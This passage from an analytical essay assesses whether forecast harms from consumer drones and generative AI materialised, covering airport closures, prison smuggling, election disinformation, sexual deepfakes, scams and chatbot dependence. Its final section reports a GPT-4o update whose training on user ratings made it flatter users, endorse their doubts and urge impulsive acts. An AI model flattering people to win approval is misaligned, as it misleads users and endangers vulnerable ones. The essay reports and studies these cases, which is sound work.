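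Nobody has found a drone or established who was responsible. Dawson (2018), in *Police ‘cannot discount the possibility’*, reports that four days after the first sighting, a senior Sussex detective said the police could not rule out that there had been no drone. The force soon withdrew the suggestion, and its chief constable said he was certain that a drone had flown. According to Gelblum (2018), he also conceded that some witnesses might have seen drones the police were using to search for the culprit. Officers held a local couple for 36 hours before releasing them without charge. The investigation closed in September 2019 after nine months and cost £800,000, according to The Week's *Gatwick drone*.

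The police concluded that there had been at least two drones. They had 129 reported sightings, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, including a pilot and airport staff. These witnesses were not fully independent, because after the first report everyone at the airport was looking for a drone. There was no wreckage or verified photograph, and the number of witnesses alone doesn't establish whether there was a drone.

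The same doubt applies to many of the closures in Europe since then. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025. The next day, Danish police blamed "a capable operator", according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025), and the prime minister spoke of an attack on critical infrastructure. Nine months later, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). However, the Danish armed forces concluded, partly from technical information, that drones had flown over military sites in September 2025.

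The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reports of drones from 11 countries between August and November 2025 and could not verify 40 of them, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). At least 14 were hobby drones or other objects, such as aircraft, ships and stars. Only four were confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova. The 40 unverified sightings can't support the conclusion that Russia was flying drones over Europe's airports, though the review doesn't show that they were false, since a small drone can easily leave no trace.

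Attention can also produce waves of sightings. Belgium's air traffic control service, skeyes, received 8 reports of unauthorised drones in 2024 and 46 in 2025. It attributes 24 of the 46 to overflights in November and says the situation returned to normal in December. Either a short campaign by a hostile state or a short panic could produce that pattern.

The losses are real whichever explanation is right. The German Aerospace Center found that drone incidents significantly disrupted flights at German airports 116 times in 2025, according to Drones Magazin's *Drone Incidents Cause Millions in Damage at Airports*. It put the cost at €60 million at least, or up to €160 million with knock-on effects, which is about €500,000 to €1.4 million per disruption. Airports reported 166 sightings in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier, according to air traffic control figures in *Mehr Drohnensichtungen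 an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026). At Berlin's airport, only 7 of 28 sightings interrupted flights. Luxembourg's airport shut twice in three days in September, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings* (2026).

The aviation authorities correctly expected harm at airports, but they concentrated on what a drone would do to an aircraft and largely missed the disruption a suspected drone could cause. The possibility that a drone was nearby was enough to close an airport, so a mistaken witness could disrupt flights as much as a saboteur could.

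### Prisons and wildfires

Smuggling into prisons by drone got much less attention than terrorism or spying, although it began early. In November 2013, police in the US state of Georgia arrested four people who were trying to fly tobacco into a state prison. A drone lets smugglers get contraband over a prison wall without bribing a guard or hiding drugs on a visitor.

Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025 and 1,497 in the following year, according to HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service. Comparable records start only in April 2020, a minister told Parliament (Richards (2025), in *Prisons*), although most published accounts of the growth begin in 2019, when there were 122 incidents. The growth since 2020 is still large. IET's *Steel grilles fitted to 13,000 prison windows to block drone smuggling* gives a total of 1,196 for the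 year to March 2024, so incidents rose by 43% the following year.

These are counts of drones that staff saw, whether or not they delivered anything. Staff record several drones seen together as one incident, and they presumably miss many flights at night. HMPPS warns that a rise may reflect more careful reporting. A single drone can carry up to 1.3 kilograms, which is a lot of drugs by prison standards, but the figures don't show what share of prison drugs arrives by air. The evidence that drones are involved is still much stronger than at airports, because prison staff have recovered some drones with their cargo.

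Interference with firefighting is rarer, but a single delay could lead to deaths or the loss of homes. In 2019, drones forced American crews to stop fighting wildfires from the air at least nine times. The operators were mostly sightseers. In the collision over Los Angeles, a man flew his drone towards the fire to look at the damage and lost sight of the drone, which then hit a plane. The plane was out of service for several days while the fire was still burning. The FAA has since fined another operator $36,770 for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire.

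### Armed drones

Security analysts were right that people would turn consumer drones into weapons. In *Hostile Drones* (2016), Chris Abbott and colleagues at Open Briefing, a British research organisation, considered attackers ranging from lone individuals to insurgents and organised criminals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also forecast drone attacks. By then Islamic State had already dropped grenades from small drones on Iraqi troops in Mosul, and in August 2018 attackers detonated two drones near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president was speaking.

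But terrorist attacks of this kind have remained rare outside war zones. In 2024 the FBI arrested a man who planned to fly explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville, but nobody seems to have carried out a deadly terrorist attack by drone in the United States. Wray's prediction that one would happen "imminently" was wrong by years at least. No terrorist group seems to have spread a chemical or biological agent by drone either, though we can learn little about such a rare event from a few years without one.

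Drones came into mass use in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Both armies began by buying hobby drones to find targets and drop grenades, then turned to first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera. Workshops could build one from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars. A lone attacker might assemble a handful of drones, but Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025.

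United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. A UN commission concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The forecast of chemical attacks also came partly true. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of dropping tear gas grenades from drones, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids in war, and international inspectors have found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench.

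Most threat models for consumer drones were right about the capability but wrong about who would use it and where, and they greatly underestimated the number of attacks. Civil regulators can hardly be blamed, since land warfare was outside their remit. Some military analysts came closer. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, argued in 2016 that cheap manufacturing would let small states and insurgents field drones in very large numbers. Attacks became common because organisations could buy parts by the million, train pilots and replace their losses every day.

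The case closest to the original fear is also the most recent. Early on 5 August 2026, an employee at Leipzig/Halle Airport found a drone with an explosive device near a Ukrainian transport plane in a restricted cargo area, and police used a robot to remove the detonator, according to Xinhua's *Drone with explosive device found at German airport* (2026). A suspected second drone hit a cargo aircraft that had broken off its landing, causing minor damage. German media later reported that investigators had found a third drone and more suspected explosives (The Straits Times, *German investigators find third drone, explosives after failed airport attack, media say*, 2026).

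Investigators believe they have identified two likely perpetrators, a Russian and a Belarusian, according to The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026). The German government has blamed Russia, and police were still searching for a suspect in November, *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026) reports. In July 2024 a parcel had already caught fire at the airport's logistics centre, part of a sabotage campaign that prosecutors in three countries attribute to Russian military intelligence, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. If the investigators are right, the drone attack was the airport attack that officials had feared, but the people behind it worked for a state at war.

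### Did the rules prevent the feared harms?

Governments and manufacturers did a good deal to prevent accidents. Registration makes owners easier to trace, airspace rules ban flights near runways, and geofencing software keeps drones out of forbidden areas. All three work best on careless people. A smuggler can leave a drone unregistered, and a soldier who builds one from parts can leave out the geofencing.

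In January 2024, the government banned drones within 400 metres of closed prisons in England and Wales. Recorded incidents then rose by 43% in the year to March 2025. The ban may have prompted staff to report more, and the rise might have been steeper without it. But smuggling drugs into a prison was already a serious crime, so a fine for flying there was unlikely to deter many smugglers. Gatwick is no better evidence that bans prevent incidents, since flying a drone within a kilometre of an airport had been illegal for almost five months when the sightings began.

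Geofencing has come closer to being tested, because in January 2025 DJI, by far the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights near American airports and began showing operators a warning instead. The FAA received 411 reports of drones near airports in the first quarter of 2025, about 25% more than a year earlier. Removing the blocks may have contributed to the increase, but they were still in place until mid-January, and a recent scare over mysterious lights in New Jersey had set many people watching the sky. In the first quarter of 2026, with the blocks still off, reports fell to 320. If geofencing had been preventing a great many incursions, reports should have stayed high.

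That comparison is weak because so many reports may be mistaken. Sensor data would be better evidence. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, used receivers near airports to pick up Remote ID, the signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position (*Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, 2021). Researchers could compare how often such receivers detect drones in forbidden airspace before and after a rule changes, or compare drones with and without geofencing. They would also need radar or cameras, because someone who means to break the rules can switch Remote ID off.

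## Did language models bring the forecast flood of disinformation?

Before OpenAI released its language models, it published lists of the harms it feared, with disinformation near the top. It later described the misuse it had found. By 2026, AI-made political content had become common in American elections. Most of the known spending on it came from domestic political groups, which ran it as ordinary advertising, and there is little evidence that it changed many votes.

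### OpenAI's first language models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse, an approach it called staged release.

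OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no sign that anyone had done so. The model could produce harmful text, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, which was already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

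OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Anyone could run the public versions on their own computer, and nobody had a reliable way to find machine-written text on the web. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. If 100 out of 10,000 articles were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false.

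OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. From June 2020, outside developers could use it only through an online interface, which let the company monitor them. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had initially focused its rules and detection systems on the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malicious software.

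OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of this misuse and had not expected the rest to be so prevalent. These are the errors of omission and ranking described earlier. OpenAI published no counts, so readers cannot tell whether medical spam outnumbered political disinformation, or by how much. The early users were also unusual, because OpenAI began with a small private trial and reviewed what developers planned to build, which gave foreign intelligence agencies good reason to stay away. Influence operations were still a real problem, since opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the misuse cases that Google DeepMind later collected.

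According to a footnote to the 2022 post, OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 would produce because it expected propagandists to use the model for long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in past influence operations. The company then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that such limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that make misleading content look popular or draw people into reading it could be the greater risk.

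The assumption about long articles was reasonable, and Iranian operators later used ChatGPT to write them. But a length limit is a weak defence even against long articles, because a propagandist can ask for one paragraph at a time. It also doesn't stop someone who wants a thousand short advertisements for a fake cure.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

In early 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model Meta had meant to share only with researchers. Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation, since people could now run a capable model without a company monitoring its use. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, arguing that the cost of producing lies was not what limited influence operations. Unlike most people in the debate, they also proposed a test: if reports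 of malicious use were still missing a few months later, people should rethink the risk.

The test could miss covert propaganda, because propagandists work hard to avoid notice. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious use had gone unreported, since journalists had found plenty of other misuse, such as students cheating on homework and a science-fiction magazine overrun by machine-written submissions. But a flood of bad stories is hard for an editor to miss, so finding it doesn't show that journalists would also have found covert propaganda.

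Fears of a flood of disinformation peaked in 2024, when many large countries held national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. At the end of the year, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They classified each case by whether its maker intended to deceive, and estimated what similar deceptive content would have cost without AI.

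In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common use in this group. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid retaliation by the government. The group also included chatbots that answered voters' questions wrongly, so not every case in it was harmless. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year of elections worldwide.

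Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each deceptive case, a campaign could have made something similar without AI for a few hundred dollars at most by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. The best-known American example was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote. It was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it almost as easily. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-made actually used a hired actor.

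Conventional fakes were also far more common than AI-generated ones. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that "cheap fakes", such as clips with misleading cuts or altered speed, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. One slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people.

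This is good evidence that AI added little to political deception in 2024, but the cost estimates apply to one item at a time, and the original fear was about very large numbers. At $200 each, 10,000 different fakes would cost $2 million without AI and very little with it. People who could have made a fake by hand also might not have bothered. The comparison with cheap fakes is more convincing because it counts what people actually did, though fact-checkers may recognise a misleading cut more easily than a good deepfake.

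### Distribution and demand

If writing a lie is already easy, making it easier may not help a propagandist much. The lie must also reach people who are inclined to believe it, and generative AI does little to help a propagandist gain an audience. A new account on X has hardly any followers, however fluent its posts are, and platforms try to remove networks of fake accounts before they gain any.

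Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe and are less sceptical when they find it, so false stories do best among those who already agree with them. These readers don't need a polished fake and may share footage from a video game. People on the other side will probably reject the story however realistic it looks. Additional false stories then mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan say that this argument may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where voters already have as much misinformation as they want. It is less reassuring about a country where one party controls most of the media, or a local contest that few voters know anything about.

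In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which used its models mainly to write posts and comments. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The scale runs from material that stays within its original online community to operations that provoke a political response or a call to violence. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, who devised the scale, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution.

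### Was 2024 a fair test?

One objection is that news reports miss covert operations. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes an Iranian network that used ChatGPT to write about the American and British elections. The network produced articles for five websites and comments in English and Spanish that more than a dozen fake personas posted on X. OpenAI could find the network because the operators used its service, but it could not have seen a similar group that ran an open model on its own machines.

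The true volume of AI disinformation in 2024 was higher than any public count, perhaps many times higher. A large effect on voters is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because material that reaches millions of people usually reaches journalists and researchers too. A small operation aimed at a few hundred people could more easily escape their notice.

Another explanation is that precautions worked. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, partly credits AI companies, which restricted political uses of their models, monitored for abuse and directed voters to official sources. Anthropic used a tool that sorts conversations by topic and found that fewer than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections, and that only a small proportion of users seeking election information tried to break Anthropic's rules. These findings are consistent with the rules deterring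 people, but also with few people wanting to break them.

Safeguards may well have reduced the number of AI fakes. They are a weaker explanation for the absence of a wider disaster, since no AI company could stop anyone from making a cheap fake, and models without effective safeguards were already available. (The general difficulty of judging harms that someone may have prevented comes up again later.)

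The forecast may also have been too early. In 2024 video models were still crude, and most campaigns had barely tried them. If so, the forecast was wrong only about timing, and the American midterms of November 2026 were a much better test.

### What changed in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, counted adverts that AI tools had generated or enhanced. By May 2026 it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 adverts and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the project had found 220 adverts and more than $137 million in spending by October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. After the vote, *Political campaigns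 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final spending figure more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

Closer searching may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The totals are probably too low, because the researchers relied on disclaimers, news reports and their own judgement of what looked artificial. In September, 69% of the adverts they had identified had no AI disclaimer.

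These counts measure AI use, though, and some of the adverts deceived nobody. Others came close to what people had feared. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that called for death to America. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity had published a series of lifelike videos in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seemed to say things like "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

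In the September count, Republican candidates and groups that supported them had sponsored 80% of the adverts, whereas many of the warnings since 2019 had been about foreign governments and anonymous trolls. Voters could often find out who had paid for an advert, even if they were not told that its pictures were false.

Spending on the adverts also fits the argument about distribution. Wesleyan estimates that sponsors spent an average of more than $600,000 in October to show each of the counted adverts. Airtime and online placement cost as much for an AI-made advert as for any other. If production had been the main obstacle, AI would have let poor campaigns compete with rich ones.

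Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, gave six chatbots false claims about subjects such as rigged voting machines. All six refused to endorse the claims, though they made some factual mistakes (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

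Every image, video and audio tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box or a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made fakes, including their own. When the researchers repeated the image prompts in October, ChatGPT had switched to cartoons. But Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images.

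The Brennan Center measured what a determined person could make, but not how many people made it. Its results still weaken the view that safeguards were preventing a flood of disinformation, because in October 2026 almost anyone could have produced a fake ballot-stuffing scene in a minute or two.

### Iran's invented journalists

A case from the same month better challenges the argument about distribution. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned an Iranian network it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and gave them biographies and social media accounts. The operators wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Persian. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that they used it to check and revise the articles and to write the letters offering them to editors at small and medium-sized news sites. Radio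 Farda reported that the network placed or republished nearly 100 articles in 12 online outlets.

In this case, better writing helped with distribution. An editor who would have rejected a clumsy pitch accepted a fluent one, and the article reached readers who trusted the site and had never heard of the author. OpenAI also said AI gave such operators more scale and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the text was authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Kapoor and Narayanan were too quick to treat production and distribution as separate problems.

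But people had done the same thing without ChatGPT. In July 2020 The Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 invented commentators who had placed more than 90 opinion articles, mostly about the Middle East, in 46 publications. That is about as many articles as the Iranian network published, in almost four times as many outlets. The Iranian operation may have needed fewer people or less skill, which would make it easier to repeat, but a hundred articles on a dozen small sites is far from a flood. There is also no public estimate of how many Americans read the articles or changed their minds because of them.

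### Did voters change their minds?

Early assessments of the midterms found no sign that AI had decided them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that experts thought the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, found that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not set off disruptive activity. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) also concluded that the adverts had failed. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. Republicans lost heavily, although groups on their side had made about 90% of the AI adverts.

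However, election results are poor evidence of whether advertising works. Without the fakes, Talarico might have won by more and the Republicans might have lost by more. A proper test would show AI-made adverts in some randomly chosen areas and conventional ones in others, then compare the votes. The comparison should be with conventional adverts because a campaign without AI would probably have spent the money on another attack on the same opponent.

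Without such a test, the best evidence comes from studies of ordinary campaigning. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. An AI-made advert would have to be unusually persuasive to do better. Campaigning may still have effects in primaries and local races, where voters know less about the candidates.

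Language models can also hold conversations, which can be more persuasive than adverts. In their 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation was probably more dangerous than cheap text. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, considerably more than political adverts usually do. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade millions of uninterested people to do so.

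## Which common harms of generative AI were missed or ranked too low?

Political disinformation had been near the top of developers' lists of risks since 2019. Sexual deepfakes, scams, emotional dependence on chatbots and careless use of their answers got less attention, and all are now common. Someone had described most of these harms before they spread, but developers usually ranked them too low or prepared for the wrong version of them.

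OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, shows what risks one developer expected. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to help test GPT-4, and it listed twelve areas of risk. They included disinformation, weapons, cyberattacks, privacy, invented facts and overreliance, which means trusting a model so much that one stops noticing its mistakes. OpenAI cautioned that the list was not a ranking, so overreliance's place at the end is little evidence that OpenAI considered it the least important. The tests and safeguards OpenAI built for each risk are better evidence of its priorities.

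### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes were used for pornography from the start. The name comes from a Reddit account that began posting pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped in in late 2017. American politicians worried more about elections. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2019, chairman Adam Schiff imagined a foreign state forging a video of a candidate taking a bribe. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had put her face into a pornographic video to silence her.

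A few months later Deeptrace, a Dutch company that detected deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. That share may be too high, because the company could count only what it could find and pornography sites are easy to search. But most deepfake videos would still have been pornographic unless the company missed more than 13,000 videos of other kinds.

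Some lawmakers had noticed the problem of sexual deepfakes. Virginia's ban on sharing them took effect in July 2019, two months before a Texas ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. The public debate therefore ranked this harm too low but didn't miss it.

"Nudify" services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, also date from 2019. The maker of an app called DeepNude withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but imitators soon replaced it. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024, he said that people had visited them more than 200 million times in six months. Surveys are a better guide to how many people have been victims. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published in 2025 by the child-safety charity Thorn, about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

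In December 2025 xAI let users of its social network, X, edit photos by publicly asking its chatbot, Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why this made abuse easier. Previously, an abuser had to find a nudify tool, upload a photo of the victim, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere. On X, the photo was often already there and Grok posted the result as a public reply, so a single message was enough.

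Demand surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its wider definition included men, children and anyone in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

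Both estimates count images, not abused people. The campaign group did not look at users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Even if a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

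X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said it would no longer let Grok's account show real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues then collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined some 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. In about 3% of these, or roughly 1,500, Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent.

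That is far below the shares in January, although part of the drop comes from a narrower definition. It is also only about 0.07% of all Grok conversations in the sample, a denominator that can make the problem look small. The total number of images matters most for victims, but the researchers could not observe it because they saw only a sample of Grok's output.

About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine, and 23% were private individuals, who had been largely absent from warnings about forged videos of politicians. Private individuals also find it hard to get the images removed. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them in three weeks. X quickly removed such images when the researchers reported them as copyright violations.

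By December 2025 xAI had plenty of warning that its tools could produce sexual images of real people. In August The Verge had reported that the company's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift even when the user hadn't asked for nudity. xAI had already identified the harm, since its usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but it released photo editing without safeguards that enforced the ban. The threshold for serious misuse in its safety framework covered only mass deaths and enormous economic damage.

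### Scams

OpenAI named phishing and impersonation among the dangers of GPT-2. It later had experts test GPT-4 for similar abuses, and they found that the model was poor at identifying targets but could write a realistic deceptive message if given background on the recipient. One expert used it to draft phishing emails to a company's employees. OpenAI reported these tests under cybersecurity, where a deceptive email is usually a way to get into a computer system.

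Many of the costliest frauds, such as romance and investment scams, can take weeks of friendly conversation. Romance scammers pose as a partner and ask for money, while investment scammers show victims fake profits so that they keep paying in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scheme it calls "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia, that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month.

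The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating and escort service, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram, a messaging app. There, human workers using ChatGPT took turns with automated replies. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of paid "missions", such as putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid as much as he could.

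Much of what they gave ChatGPT was ordinary office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analysed the accounts and wrote daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. In another scheme, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers and FBI officials who could recover money that people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English", and had it make a fake bar association membership card. Testing whether a model writes a good phishing email does not measure how much it helps with these tasks.

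OpenAI could not verify how much either group stole. It also thought that the choice of targets and the way of reaching them mattered a great deal, however much AI the scammers used. Paid adverts seem to have brought in Date Bait's victims.

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of all losses to investment scams. Romance scams of all kinds cost victims $929 million. Recovery scams like False Witness drew more than 10,500 complaints and an estimated $1.4 billion in losses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The average loss of about $133,000 per complaint is so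 high that it may include what victims lost to the original fraud.

The AI figures are probably too low, as the FBI suggests. A victim may later recognise that a voice was cloned but has no way to tell that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate a love letter. But the $893 million also includes frauds that would have happened without AI. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI had caused all $893 million in losses, and none the year before, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise.

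These numbers are too uncertain to show that developers ranked scams too low. It is clearer that developers misjudged how scammers would use their models. OpenAI tested for a deceptive email, while criminals also used its models to run a scam business in several languages.

### Flattery, dependence and distress

People were becoming emotionally attached to chatbots before the web existed. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and warned about this in a 1976 book.

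OpenAI knew of the risk too. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, it noted that sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat back the answer a user would prefer, could get worse in larger models. It also urged developers to consider how a change in a model's tone or apparent personality might affect people. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, has a separate section on emotional reliance. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if to a friend, with remarks such as "This is our last day together". These cases appeared benign to OpenAI, which promised to study them further.

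In late April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains frankly how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

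OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. No test before the update's release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the problem and had researchers working on emotional reliance. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

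A trial of that kind is misleading as a test for flattery, because people enjoy being flattered and the harm shows up as a good result. OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. An assessment that was reasonable in 2024 could therefore be out of date by 2025, even for the same model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) has the best public figures on how many users may be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small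 changes in method could change such low rates considerably.

The figures describe who uses ChatGPT but don't show how it affects them. According to a federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. To learn whether chatbots increase that danger, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

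In a trial published in March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare users with non-users.

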